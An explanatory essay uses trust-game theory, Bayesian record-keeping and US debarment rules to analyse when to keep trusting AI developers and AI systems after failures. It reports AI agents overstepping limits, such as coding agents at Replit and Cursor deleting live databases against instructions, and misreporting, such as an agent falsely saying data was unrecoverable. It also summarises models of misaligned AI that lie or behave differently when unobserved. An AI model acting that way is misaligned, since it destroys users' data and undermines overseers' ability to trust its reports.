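# Deciding When to Trust an AI Developer or AI System Whose Past Misconduct Cannot Be Punished

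## The decision and why punishment is unavailable

Deciding whether to trust someone you cannot punish is a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other parties choose. One party, the principal, repeatedly decides whether to trust another, the agent. The principal gains from trusting if the agent behaves well and loses if it does not, but cannot punish the agent for past misconduct. Economists developed the theory mainly for lenders and borrowers and for buyers and sellers. Customers and governments that depend on AI developers face the same problem, as does anyone who gives work to an AI system.

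In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about a week building an app with an AI coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission. On 18 July he reported that it had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). The agent's messages then wrongly stated that he could not recover the data. "I will never trust Replit again," he said (TechSpot, *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database*).

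That left him to choose between giving the agent the same wide permissions again, giving it narrower ones, and no longer using it. He was using it again on 19 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), and on 20 July it broke another instruction to leave the code alone. Late that year, in a post for SaaStr (2025), he described more than ten working apps he had built on Replit and called its agent part of his team.

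Going back was not obviously a mistake on any of these occasions. But a developer that can count on its customers to come back has less reason to spend money preventing the next deletion.

### The trust game

We can model the choice as a game in which the principal first decides whether to trust the agent. If it does not, both sides get 0. If it does, the agent either honours the trust, which gives each side 1, or betrays it, which gives the principal −L and the agent 1 + g. Betrayal here means deliberate misconduct. L is the principal's loss, and g, the temptation, is how much more the agent earns from betrayal than from honest conduct. Both are positive. *Community Enforcement of Trust* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2018) uses the same payoffs, with a lender as the principal and a borrower as the agent.

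One set of numbers makes the game concrete: L = 4 and g = 2.

| Outcome | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| The principal does not trust | 0 | 0 |
| The principal trusts and the agent honours the trust | 1 | 1 |
| The principal trusts and the agent betrays | −L = −4 | 1 + g = 3 |

One unit represents the value of a good week's work. A customer who trusts a developer gains one unit if the developer keeps its promises and loses four if it quietly skips a promised safeguard. Skipping the safeguard triples the developer's profit for the week.

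In a single play, an agent that already holds the principal's trust gets 3 by betraying it and 1 by honouring it, so it betrays. The principal can work this out beforehand. It would get −4 by trusting and 0 by not trusting, so it does not trust. Both end with 0, although both would have got 1 if the principal had trusted and the agent had honoured that trust. Good intentions on the principal's side do not help, and neither does a promise from the agent, because the promise changes none of the payoffs.

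In the trust game, only the player who moves second has a reason to deviate, because a principal that expects good behaviour prefers to trust. Bhaskar and Thomas prove that the same is true of any two-player game in which each player moves at most once and both do better under the efficient outcome than they would if each played the game once in its own interest. In the prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, by contrast, each player gains by cheating the other.

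An honest agent can also fail involuntarily, as when a borrower loses her job or a careful developer ships a bug. In the running example this happens 5% of the time, and from outside it looks just like betrayal. The two 1s in the table are averages that already include these failures. The principal gets about 1.26 when an honest agent succeeds and −4, the same as after a betrayal, when an honest agent fails. The agent gets about 1.05 after a success and 0 after an involuntary failure.

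A fine would solve the problem if the principal could impose one. Suppose it charged the agent an amount F after every bad outcome. An honest agent would pay 5% of the time and a dishonest one every time, so the agent would get 1 − 0.05F from honouring trust and 3 − F from betraying it. Honouring trust would be better for the agent once F exceeded about 2.1. That is a little over half of what the principal loses in a betrayal, so the fine would not have to be severe.

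### Playing more than once

In a repeated game, the parties play the same small game each period and see some of what happened before. A party's conduct can therefore affect how the principal treats it later, which is the only leverage the principal has when it cannot fine anyone.

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing only its own plan. In a single play of the trust game, the only equilibrium outcome is no trust. The same is true when the game is repeated a fixed number of times and both sides know the number. In the last period, the agent has no future trust to lose and would betray, so the principal withholds trust. The agent therefore has no future trust to lose in the period before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Without a known last period, this reasoning has no starting point, and equilibria with trust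 become possible. Trust is still not guaranteed, because "never trust, always betray" remains an equilibrium however long the game lasts.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the agent values next period's payoff relative to this period's. The running example sets it at 0.9, so a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 today if it arrives next period and 0.81 if it arrives the period after. The discount factor can represent impatience or, in this example, a 10% chance each period that the relationship ends for unrelated reasons.

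Now suppose that any bad outcome, whatever its cause, ended trust for good. By honouring trust today, the agent gives up the extra 2. In return, it has a 0.95 probability of keeping a relationship worth about 6.9 in total, or about 5.9 after discounting, so it would honour trust. Exclusion, meaning a period in which the principal does not trust an agent that misbehaved, could therefore be a more than strong enough penalty in this example, if someone would carry it out.

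Agents also differ in type, a lasting trait that the principal cannot observe. In *Trust and betrayals*, Pei (2021) studies a seller whose type is the private cost of making an effort. Low effort earns the seller 1, and high effort earns 1 minus that cost. If the payoffs are rescaled so that high effort earns 1, a cost of two thirds gives the running example's temptation of 2, while a cost of one third gives a temptation of only 0.5. Buyers can only form a belief about a seller's cost from past conduct, and that belief is the seller's reputation. Every type of seller in Pei's model is still tempted in any single sale, so learning the type does not by itself make betrayal unattractive.

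### Three reasons past misconduct goes unpunished

Often the principal can only withhold trust. Software owns nothing that a customer could claim, and contracts with its developers tend to offer little. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover business use of the company's AI models, provide the service "as is". They exclude damages for lost data and cap any remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, as far as the law allows. The main exception is for third-party claims, such as a copyright suit against the customer. Disputes go to arbitration, and the customer gives up the right to join a class action. The customer can still leave at any time by giving notice.

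Those are one company's standard terms, and a large buyer may negotiate better ones. Still, such terms exclude the kind of loss Lemkin suffered, a deleted database. Gil reported in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that Replit offered Lemkin a refund, but that was the company's decision and not a penalty he could impose. The refund was probably small, since the day before the deletion Lemkin had put his extra charges for three and a half days' work at $607.70. Governments, unlike customers, can legislate fines. Those that have not done so, or have settled for voluntary commitments, are in roughly the same position as the customer.

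A principal may also have a way to punish an agent but be unwilling to use it when the time comes. Suppose it vows to withhold trust from any agent that misbehaves. After a betrayal, the damage is done, and only the agent's behaviour this time matters. If the principal expects good behaviour, trusting is worth 1 and keeping the vow is worth 0. Keeping the vow therefore requires commitment, which is the power to bind oneself now to a later action that one will then not want to take. A principal without commitment follows the myopic rule, granting trust in each period exactly when the current expected payoff is positive, which is when the probability of good behaviour exceeds a threshold.

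Lemkin explained his return in almost these terms. In posts that SFist (2025) reproduced, he wrote that he was not loyal to the company but that the app had its advantages "for now", including that he already knew it. He went back on 19 July, the day before Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was separating test databases from live ones, so the announcement could not have prompted his return. His later enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because the product had changed by then and a second look was reasonable on any theory.

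A similar case followed in April 2026, when Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that supplies software to car rental firms. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said afterwards that he would keep using AI every day and that "you'd be stupid not to". Crane was speaking of AI in general and did not promise to keep using Cursor.

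A principal with a long future ahead of it has a reason to keep excluding an agent that betrayed it, because giving in would teach the agent that it can betray without lasting consequences. Repeated-game theory has equilibria in which the principal does hold out. But after a betrayal, both sides would gain from starting over, and an agent that foresees this will discount the threat of exclusion. The threat is more credible when the agent would misbehave again if let back in, because the principal then loses nothing by staying away. That condition is harder to meet than it looks, and with some kinds of records of past conduct, exclusion cannot be sustained at all.

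The last reason is that the party deciding today may not be the party that was harmed. In Pei's model, a new buyer arrives each period, buys at most once and never returns. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, there is a large population of lenders, each of whom meets a given borrower only once. A lender who expects repayment "has no interest in punishing a borrower for her past transgressions", because she wronged someone else and any improvement in her future conduct will benefit someone else. Similarly, a company that signed up for Replit in August 2025 had good reason to treat what happened to Lemkin's database as evidence about the risk to its own, but no reason to punish Replit for it.

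Theorists have studied contagion as a way for principals to punish as a group. One act of cheating sets off retaliation that spreads from partner to partner until cooperation collapses, which gives everyone a reason not to cheat first. But contagion needs a very small community, and an AI developer may have millions of customers. Bhaskar and Thomas point to experiments by Duffy and Ochs, who found cooperation between randomly matched players hard to sustain even in groups of six to ten people. In Bhaskar and Thomas's model, no one punishes a lender who lends to a defaulter when other lenders refuse.

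These obstacles can occur together, but they need different remedies. A liability clause backed by substantial funds provides a means of punishment where none existed. It doesn't help a customer whose only means of punishment is a boycott that she will abandon next week; she needs a way to commit herself to it. A better public record helps newcomers judge an agent, but it gives them no motive to punish one that they now expect to behave.

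### Who is the principal and who is the agent

When the agent is an AI developer, the principal may be a user, a business customer or a government. Trust can mean handing over confidential data, building a product on the developer's model, or letting the developer decide when a model is safe to release. The developer betrays that trust if it knowingly breaks a promise, for instance by skipping a safety test to save time. If it tests honestly and misses a flaw, the failure is involuntary.

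When the agent is an AI system, the principal is whoever gives it permissions, which can include the developer when it uses its own systems. Trusting the system might mean giving it write access to a database. The stake, or how much the principal risks in one act of trust, then depends on how much data the system can reach and whether a backup exists elsewhere.

One incident can raise questions about whether to trust both an AI system and its developer. Lemkin wrote that his complaint was about the company, not the app. The coding agent had run a command against his instructions, and the company had let it work on a single database used for both testing and live data, an arrangement SaaStr later called the biggest issue of all. A customer could reasonably trust the system less and the developer more after such an incident, or the reverse.

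For AI systems, the line between betrayal and involuntary failure is hard to draw. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an AI agent to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it began deleting them. This looks like an accident, since SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that her instruction was likely lost when the software compressed a large inbox to fit the model's working memory. By contrast, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had standing instructions against destructive commands and ran one anyway, on what its own output called a guess. An agent's explanation of its actions is poor evidence in either direction, since these systems also generate false accounts of what they have done.

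SmarterArticles also reports a test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had granted in 19.2% of cases. That figure does not separate deliberate oversteps from accidental ones, so it can't be used to estimate the 5% in the running example. The 5% is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

It is also not always clear what counts as the same agent from one period to the next. *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory* (Kreps, 1990) showed that a reputation can belong to a lasting name, such as a firm's, while the people behind it change. An AI developer can go further and replace the whole system overnight while keeping the name. The agent that Lemkin praised in late 2025 was the third version of Replit's agent, a newer system than the one that had deleted his database in July.

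## Making this period's decision: the threshold and the estimate

Under the myopic rule, the principal compares q, its estimate of the probability that the agent will behave well this time, with the trust threshold, the lowest q at which trusting is worthwhile. The principal calculates the threshold from its own possible gains and losses alone, and estimates q from what it knows about the agent.

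### Where the threshold comes from

A principal that trusts the agent gets 1 with probability q and −L with probability 1 − q, so on average it gets q − (1 − q)L. If it does not trust, it gets 0. Trusting is therefore better when

q > L / (1 + L).

In the running example, L is 4, so the threshold is 0.8. A principal that estimates q at 0.95 gains 0.75 on average by trusting, and one that estimates it at 0.7 loses 0.5.

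If the loss from a betrayal is no greater than the gain from honest conduct, a better-than-even chance of honesty is enough to justify trust. A loss nine times the gain raises the threshold to 0.9, and a loss 99 times the gain raises it to 0.99. Ordinary experience is not much help at the higher thresholds, because the principal would need about 300 dealings in a row without a bad one to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% go wrong.

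The value of q reflects the agent's intentions, not its results. The payoff of 1 already allows for the 5% of cases in which an honest agent fails. A principal that prefers to use the agent's success rate must lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.76 (95% of 0.8). An agent that succeeds 78% of the time is therefore worth trusting here. Comparing 78% with 0.8 would count accidental failures twice.

The sociologist James Coleman treated trust as a bet in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, a lecture from 1981–82. If P is the chance that the other party is trustworthy, G the gain if it is and L the loss if it is not, one should trust when P/(1 − P) is greater than L/G. This is equivalent to P times G exceeding (1 − P) times L, and setting G to 1 gives the threshold above.

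Coleman's main example was a banker at Hambros in London. A Norwegian shipowner rang on a Friday afternoon and asked for £200,000 within half an hour, because an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without payment. The banker arranged it by telex and telephone, with no contract. He knew what Hambros could lose, but the gain was future business from the shipowner, which was harder to price. If that business was worth £10,000, the odds of repayment had to be better than 20 to 1, a probability of just over 95%. Coleman thought that P was often the least certain of the three quantities, and that people look for information mainly to move their estimate of it well above or below the critical point.

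### What belongs in the payoff

The 0 for not trusting is a simplification, since the principal usually has other options. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, criticised Coleman's model and a later one by Snijders and Keren for ending the game when trust is refused. In James's model, a principal that does not trust the agent still employs it, but pays to monitor its work. Other principals might go to a competitor or do the job themselves.

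Suppose the best alternative is worth y, and that trusting the agent also involves a cost c, for reviewing its work or keeping a backup. The principal should then trust when q − (1 − q)L − c is greater than y, which means when

q > (L + y + c) / (1 + L).

| Situation | L | y | c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Another supplier, or the same agent under close watch, is worth 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 |
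| Reviewing the work costs 0.25 and prevents nothing | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| A backup costs 0.25 and cuts the loss to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| The harm is permanent and worth 19 in total | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The backup is the most useful of these. It costs a quarter of what a good period earns, and it makes it worthwhile to trust an agent the principal would otherwise have to turn away. The good alternative makes the principal more demanding, even though the agent is no worse. A customer who has learned one tool and would have to start again with the next has a lower y and can reasonably put up with more.

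The myopic rule leaves out how today's decision will affect the agent's later behavior and what the principal would learn about the agent by trusting it. It still counts lasting damage in full. If a betrayal leaks customer records and the principal loses 0.4 in every period from now on, the total loss at a discount factor of 0.9 is 4, the same as a single loss of 4 today.

Past harm does not belong in the payoff. Lemkin had already lost his database when he decided whether to use Replit's agent again, so the loss counted equally on both sides of the comparison. The deletion was still evidence about q, and also about L, since he had learned that the agent was working directly on live data. Likewise, a refund that the customer keeps either way gives him no reason to come back, except as a sign of how the company will treat him next time.

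People find this part of the rule hardest to accept, because nothing in the calculation punishes the agent for what it did. A bad record reduces trust in the agent only to the extent that it predicts further misconduct.

### Estimating q from a record

James also objected that Coleman takes the probability as given and doesn't explain how the principal arrives at it. The principal can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

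Suppose there are two types of agent. A reliable agent always intends to honour trust, while an opportunist intends to honour it half the time and betrays it otherwise. Before seeing any record, the principal believes with probability 0.9 that the agent is reliable, perhaps because nine in ten comparable agents have been. The principal's q is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, so it trusts the agent.

Now it sees one failure and cannot tell the cause. A reliable agent fails 5% of the time. An opportunist betrays half the time, which always causes a failure, and fails 5% of the time otherwise, for a total of 52.5%. An opportunist is therefore 10.5 times as likely to fail as a reliable agent. Dividing the initial 9-to-1 odds that the agent is reliable by 10.5 gives about 0.86 to 1, a probability of 0.46. The new q is 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5, or about 0.73, which is below the 0.8 threshold, so it stops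 trusting the agent.

A reliable agent is only twice as likely to succeed as an unreliable one (95% against 47.5%), so one success doubles the odds. The probability that the agent is reliable rises to 0.63 and q rises to about 0.82, so trust resumes.

| Record | Probability that the agent is reliable | q | Average payoff from trusting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Trust |
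| 1 failure | 0.46 | 0.73 | −0.35 | Do not trust |
| 1 failure, 1 success | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.08 | Trust |
| 2 failures, 4 successes | 0.57 | 0.78 | −0.08 | Do not trust |
| 2 failures, 5 successes | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.31 | Trust |

It takes between three and four successes to cancel the evidence of one failure. One success was enough here because the principal's initial estimate was well above the threshold, so it had to recover only part of the drop. The order of events doesn't affect the final estimate, so an agent with one success before its first failure would have kept the principal's trust.

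While trust is suspended, the principal sees no successes of its own with the agent. The success that restores trust has to come from somewhere else, such as another customer's experience or a trial on less important work. Successes chosen by the agent are much weaker evidence, because an opportunist also has some good results to show.

The result depends on the starting probability and on how often careful agents fail. A principal that began with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9 would still have had a q of about 0.82 after the failure and would not have stopped trusting. Two principals can therefore reason correctly about the same incident and disagree about what to do. A single failure is also weaker evidence of bad faith when careful agents fail often. If they failed 10% of the time and the average payoffs were unchanged, one failure would leave q at about 0.81, just enough for trust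 to continue.

The principal can learn more from finding out why the agent failed than from several further observations. If an investigation proves that the failure was an accident, the agent was honouring trust at the time, which a reliable agent does twice as often as an opportunist. The failure therefore counts in the agent's favour as much as a success would, and q rises to about 0.97. If the investigation proves a deliberate betrayal, the agent cannot be of the reliable type. Its q drops to 0.5, and no number of later successes will raise it as long as types never change. If the cause stays unclear, as it often will with an AI system, q stays at 0.73.

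This calculation assumes that the opportunist's behaviour is fixed. "Half the time" is a guess, and an agent that knows how the principal calculates may choose to behave differently.

### When an old record loses force

In practice, agents change, so how much a past record should count depends on how much of what produced it is still there. If types never changed, a failure would count as much after ten years as after ten days, and a principal with no new observations would stay at 0.73 and never trust the agent again.

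Suppose there is a 10% chance each period that someone replaces the agent, without the principal knowing, with a new one drawn from the original pool, in which nine in ten are reliable. The principal's belief then drifts back towards 0.9 even without new evidence. If the belief starts at 0.46, q takes four periods to get back above 0.8. The exclusion then ends without any apology or evidence of reform.

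The principal does not have to wait when it can see that something has changed. A new model may replace the one that deleted a database, or new managers may take over a developer that broke its promises. If the replacement has nothing in common with what came before, the principal should return to its starting belief. But usually something carries over, such as the same training methods or the same pressure to release early. If the principal thinks there is an even chance that the old type has survived the change, the probability that the agent is reliable rises from 0.46 to 0.68 and q rises to 0.84, which would be enough to restore trust in this case.

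The same reasoning applies to good records. After five successes and no failures, the principal is more than 99% sure that the agent is reliable, and would keep trusting it after a single failure. If the developer then releases an entirely new model under the old name, the old record should no longer count, and the principal should stop trusting the new model after its first failure, just as it would with a stranger. A customer who ignores the old model's failures because "it's a new version" but still counts its successes is making a mistake in the developer's favour.

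A record is also weaker evidence when the task changes. Hundreds of well-written functions are little evidence that an agent will leave a live database alone. A failure on one task can still help predict behavior on another if both depend on the same habit, such as asking before doing something irreversible.

### A written version of the rule

United States federal purchasing regulations contain something close to the myopic rule. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.4* (2026) governs when federal agencies may stop doing business with a contractor. Agencies may suspend a contractor temporarily, during an investigation or court case, or debar it for a set period. They may do either only to protect the government and "not for purposes of punishment".

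The official in charge must judge the contractor's "present responsibility". The subpart does not define the term, but the word "present" indicates that the judgment is mainly about the contractor as it is now. A conviction for fraud or a history of failing to perform allows the official to debar the contractor but does not require it. The contractor then has the burden of showing that it is responsible now and that debarment is unnecessary. In the terms of the running example, the failure has lowered q to 0.73, and the contractor has to bring it back above 0.8.

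The official should consider a list of 17 factors, and most of them make sense as evidence about q. A contractor looks worse if it has a pattern of wrongdoing, if the misconduct was widespread inside the company or if its leaders tolerated it, all of which suggest a lasting trait. It looks better if it had effective controls beforehand, reported its own misconduct promptly, investigated fully and shared the results. New controls, disciplinary action and enough time to fix the cause are reasons to think the contractor has changed since.

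The official also considers whether the contractor has paid its liabilities and made full restitution. This factor fits less well because it concerns harm already done. It can still be evidence of the contractor's character if honest companies are more likely to pay willingly, but a payment forced by a court is much weaker evidence.

Debarment should generally last no more than three years. The official can extend it to protect the government, but not solely because of the facts behind the original decision. That limit is sensible if contractors change enough in three years to make the old evidence a poor guide, but it is too lenient for those that do not. The official can also shorten a debarment for listed reasons, including a genuine change of ownership or management. A company cannot easily get the same result by changing its name, because the subpart treats a new business with similar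 managers, owners or principal employees as a possible affiliate of the old one, and the official may debar affiliates too. A developer that releases a new model with the same team and methods raises much the same question of whether to treat the new model as a continuation of the old one.

The government can also make exceptions to the exclusion when it needs the contractor. Agencies may let existing contracts continue, and an agency head can approve new business by stating a compelling reason in writing. One would expect this of a principal that trusts again as soon as trusting benefits it. But the regulation is otherwise stricter than the myopic rule. A contractor becomes ineligible for new contracts as soon as an agency proposes to debar it, before any decision. In comments that appear in the Federal Register, respondents to an earlier rulemaking called this particularly unwarranted where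 no court had yet ruled and the facts were still in dispute. Under the myopic rule, they would be right only where q was still above the threshold while the decision was pending. And the length of a debarment has to match the seriousness of its cause. This resembles sentencing, although a serious offence may also be a sign of a larger L next time.

Officials may also sign an administrative agreement that restricts a contractor's conduct instead of excluding the contractor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explained in 2015. The official must enter the agreement in a government database, generally within three working days. If the contractor gets into trouble again, later officials should consider the agreement, among other things.

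The Congressional Research Service contrasts these protective exclusions with ones that Congress has written into statutes, often to punish contractors or induce them to obey the law. A contractor that underpays its workers on federal construction projects, in breach of the Davis-Bacon Act, faces a mandatory three-year exclusion, which the statute provides no way to waive. But when an agency debars a contractor under the regulation, courts can overturn the debarment if the officials were trying to punish.

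The wording of these rules may soon change. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026) tracks a rewrite of the entire regulation. The part that contains these rules was in the second set of proposals, issued on 18 September 2026.

### Trusting an AI whose aims are unknown

The two types in the Bayesian example differ only in how often they honour trust. An AI system can also be better informed than the principal, or able to do things the principal cannot. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses when a principal should hand decisions to such a system, given uncertainty about its values, its accuracy and its "reach" (the range of problems and options open to it).

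Whether it is rational to delegate depends on how much the principal hands over. Delegating every decision is rational only if the principal expects to agree with the agent's preferences after learning what the agent believes and wants. Hardly any real agent meets that condition. But for a particular kind of task, an agent with somewhat different values can still be the better choice if it knows more than the principal.

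In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she decides herself, she opens it and gets 2 on average. Bob knows one value that is not in the box, but his payoff differs from hers by a constant, either +4 or −3, which makes him too willing or too reluctant to open it. If Alice lets him decide, she gets about 1.92. Without the bias, she would get about 2.33. His extra knowledge raises her average payoff by 0.33 and his bias lowers it by 0.42, so she should keep the decision. If the −3 were −1, it would no longer change any of his choices, and she would get about 2.17 by letting him decide.

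Reach can matter more than either. In another example, Bob has the same values and beliefs as Alice but can also reach two good boxes that she cannot. Averaged over the available boxes, she gets about 0.67 by herself and 1.9 through him, so she would still gain if he kept a fee of 1. In the trust game, greater reach raises the gain from honoured trust. But an agent whose access lets it do more good can usually do more damage too. Doubling the gain to 2 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.67 if the loss stays at 4, but raises it to 0.89 if the loss grows to 16.

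When principal and agent face the same problems, Herrmann and colleagues compare expected losses from wrong decisions, counting missed gains as losses. In the running example, this gives the same threshold of 0.8 as before. For agents with different reach, they define a net score, which is those losses minus the gains from right decisions. As they define it, the score counts each gain twice, once as a loss avoided and once as a gain received. A principal who used it in the running example would trust at any q above 0.67, including the 0.73 after a failure, when trusting loses 0.35 on average. When the net score and the expected payoff disagree, the principal should go by the expected payoff.

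*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) takes a more suspicious view. A hospital decides which additional facts about its patients to show an AI, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if they need it and −1 if they don't, and not treating them is worth 0. An aligned AI reports truthfully, while a misaligned one tries to do as much harm as possible, limited only by the requirement that its report agree with what the hospital already knows, such as the overall share of patients who need treatment.

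The hospital puts a weight α on the worst case and 1 − α on the best, and α can stand for the probability that the AI is misaligned. In a group where fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the hospital can choose its data so that the AI can single out at most a certain share of the patients, say 10%. At best all of those patients need the treatment, and at worst none do, so the hospital gains or loses 0.1. Using the AI is therefore worthwhile if α is below one half, which is the myopic rule with a loss equal to the gain.

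Limiting the AI's influence can become the best choice when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half, because the AI then has more ways to lie without contradicting the known totals. If 40% of patients need treatment, full disclosure yields 0.4 at best and −0.6 at worst. Limiting the AI's influence to about 20% of patients yields 0.2 at best and −0.2 at worst. The hospital should disclose fully if α is below one third, limit the AI's influence if α is between one third and one half, and give it no influence if α is higher. In the middle range, a principal that can choose only between full trust and none would do worse than one that can also limit the AI's influence.

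Fudenberg and Liang's rule averages over two cases, so it differs from the expected-payoff rule only in how low a payoff it assigns to the misaligned case, but the effect can be large. Suppose the principal in the running example learns from the record as before, but assumes that an opportunist will certainly betray it this time. It then needs to be 80% sure that the agent is reliable, instead of 60%. With no record, it is 90% sure, so it still trusts the agent. After a failure, it waits for three successes before trusting again, instead of one.

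That extra caution is reasonable when the next opportunity differs from those in the record. An opportunist that behaved well half the time on small jobs may have been waiting for a large one, and an AI system may behave differently when it can tell that nobody is checking. In such cases the principal has no good estimate of how often an opportunist honours trust, and zero is a safer guess than one half. If the next job is much like the earlier ones, assuming zero discards useful information, and the principal turns down work that was worth accepting.

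A principal could go further and consider only the worst case, by setting α to 1. It would then never trust anyone able to betray it, however good their record, because the worst outcome of trusting is always −L and the worst outcome of refusing is 0. In the running example, refusing a new agent would forgo an average payoff of 0.75 per period. A principal that maximizes expected payoff would also refuse if L were so large that no record the agent could realistically build would raise q above the threshold.

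## What the rule does to the agent's incentives

An agent that knows the principal follows the myopic rule can work out what it would lose by betraying the principal. In the running example, betrayal earns the agent 2 more than honest conduct this period. In return, the agent can lose only the principal's trust in later periods, and only if the principal's estimate q is then below 0.8.

Misconduct therefore has no consequences for the agent unless it pushes q below the threshold at some later date. In the Bayesian example with reliable agents and opportunists, a principal that has seen five successes and then two failures still puts q at 0.86, so an agent with five successes could betray twice in a row without losing any period of trust.

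A principal that anticipated this would stop estimating q that way. Because q is an estimate of what the agent will actually do, a bad record can then lower it only if agents with bad records do behave worse, which is a harder condition to meet. Some agents may behave worse because of a lasting trait, such as a high cost of honest work. But if agents differ only in their pasts, the condition requires that an agent with a bad record have less to lose from another betrayal than an agent with a good one. Whether it has less to lose depends on how long the relationship may last and on what the principal can see.

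### When both sides know the last period

If both sides know which period is the last, there is no trust in that period, so there is none in the period before it, and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It works because the record never affects q. In a twelve-week contract, the customer's q for week 12 is zero whatever the developer did in the first eleven, so good conduct in week 11 brings the developer no later benefit.

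Neither a more patient developer nor a longer contract would help. The conclusion is hard to believe of real people when the contract lasts a thousand weeks, and it rests on the strong assumption that both sides are certain of the end date and of how the other will reason at every step. A suspicion that the developer might simply be honest can invalidate the argument.

For a prisoner's dilemma with no known last period, the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the "grim strategy" of cooperating until someone cheats and never cooperating again. The equivalent in the trust game is permanent exclusion after one failure, which was more than enough to deter betrayal at a discount factor of 0.9. With the running example's payoffs, it still works at any discount factor above about 0.70. If the discount factor reflects only the chance that the relationship continues, this threshold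 means the agent must expect the relationship to last a little over three periods on average. The relationship can therefore be fairly short, as long as its end is not known beforehand. A developer that announces a closing date for a product loses this incentive, unless it has other things to sell to people who will remember how it behaved.

### Exclusion that enforces itself

Ending trust for good is a harsh response when 5% of honest work fails by accident. Bhaskar and Thomas look instead for the shortest exclusion that still deters betrayal. Call its length K, the discount factor δ and the rate of involuntary failure λ. Let U₀ be the total value, to an agent in good standing, of its present and future dealings, and let U_K be the same for an agent at the start of its exclusion. Then

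U₀ = 1 + δ[(1 − λ)U₀ + λU_K] and U_K = δ^K × U₀.

Betrayal brings an extra g today. It costs the agent its good standing, but an honest agent would have lost that anyway with probability λ. The agent therefore honours trust if

g ≤ δ(1 − λ)(U₀ − U_K).

Solving the first two equations and substituting gives

g ≤ δ(1 − λ)(1 − δ^K) / [1 − δ(1 − λ) − λδ^(K+1)].

With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.05, the right-hand side takes these values:

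| Length of exclusion | Largest temptation it deters | Agent's total value in good standing | Long-run share of periods with trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.82 | 9.57 | 95% |
| 2 periods | 1.50 | 9.21 | 91% |
| 3 periods | 2.07 | 8.91 | 87% |
| 4 periods | 2.55 | 8.66 | 83% |
| Permanent | 5.90 | 6.90 | 0% |

The temptation in the running example is 2, so exclusion must last at least three periods. Accidents make the problem worse because they trigger exclusions and weaken the incentive. If honest agents failed 10% of the time, exclusion would have to last four periods, and the principal would trust the agent in only 71% of periods.

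If the threat works, nobody betrays, and every excluded agent simply had an accident. The principals know this, so it seems that a myopic principal should readmit such an agent immediately, since it did nothing wrong and has every reason to behave well in future.

Bhaskar and Thomas avoid this by starting an exclusion only when an agent in good standing fails. The agent then returns on schedule, whatever it does in the meantime. Suppose a principal trusts an agent during its exclusion. The agent gets 3 by betraying and 1 by honouring trust, and its future is the same either way, so it betrays. The principal's q for an excluded agent is therefore zero, and refusing is its best choice this period, even if it has made no commitment and has no interest in punishing anyone.

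The exclusion is self-enforcing because an excluded agent has nothing to lose by betraying trust, so principals have no reason to trust it. A seemingly stricter rule that restarted the clock after each new failure would undermine the exclusion. An agent in its last excluded period would then have as much to lose as one in good standing, so it would honour trust, and a principal would gain by trusting it early.

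Principals also need to know the agent's whole history. Suppose an agent failed in week 10 and again in week 12. If it was in good standing in week 10, that failure excluded it until week 14. The second failure happened because someone trusted it too early, so it does not count, and the agent still returns in week 14. If the agent was already serving an exclusion in week 10 that ended before week 12, the second failure does count, and the agent stays out until week 16. To tell these cases apart, a principal has to know the agent's standing in week 10. That depends on earlier failures, and whether those counted depends on still earlier ones.

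### How a time limit on exact records undoes exclusion

Few records go back that far. In the United States, as Bhaskar and Thomas note, credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy from a person's record after seven or ten years, depending on the type of bankruptcy. About 90% of the 113 countries with credit bureaus limit how long negative information stays on file. Amazon's summary of a seller's performance covers twelve months.

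Suppose each customer sees exactly what happened in each of the last three periods and nothing earlier, and customers plan to refuse any agent with a failure in that window. An agent with no failures in the window would gain 2 but lose 2.07 by betraying, so it would honour trust.

An agent whose only visible failure was exactly three periods ago has the same incentives as an agent with a clean window. The old failure will be out of sight next period, so if the agent honours trust today and has no accident, the next customer will see a clean window. If it fails, it faces three periods of exclusion. An agent with a clean window would honour trust, so this one would too. Today's customer can see the date of the failure and work this out. Trusting is worth 1 and refusing is worth 0, so the customer trusts.

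Every customer reasons the same way, which shortens the exclusion to two periods. An exclusion that short deters only temptations up to 1.50, so agents with clean records now gain by betraying. Customers foresee this, so they don't trust any agent.

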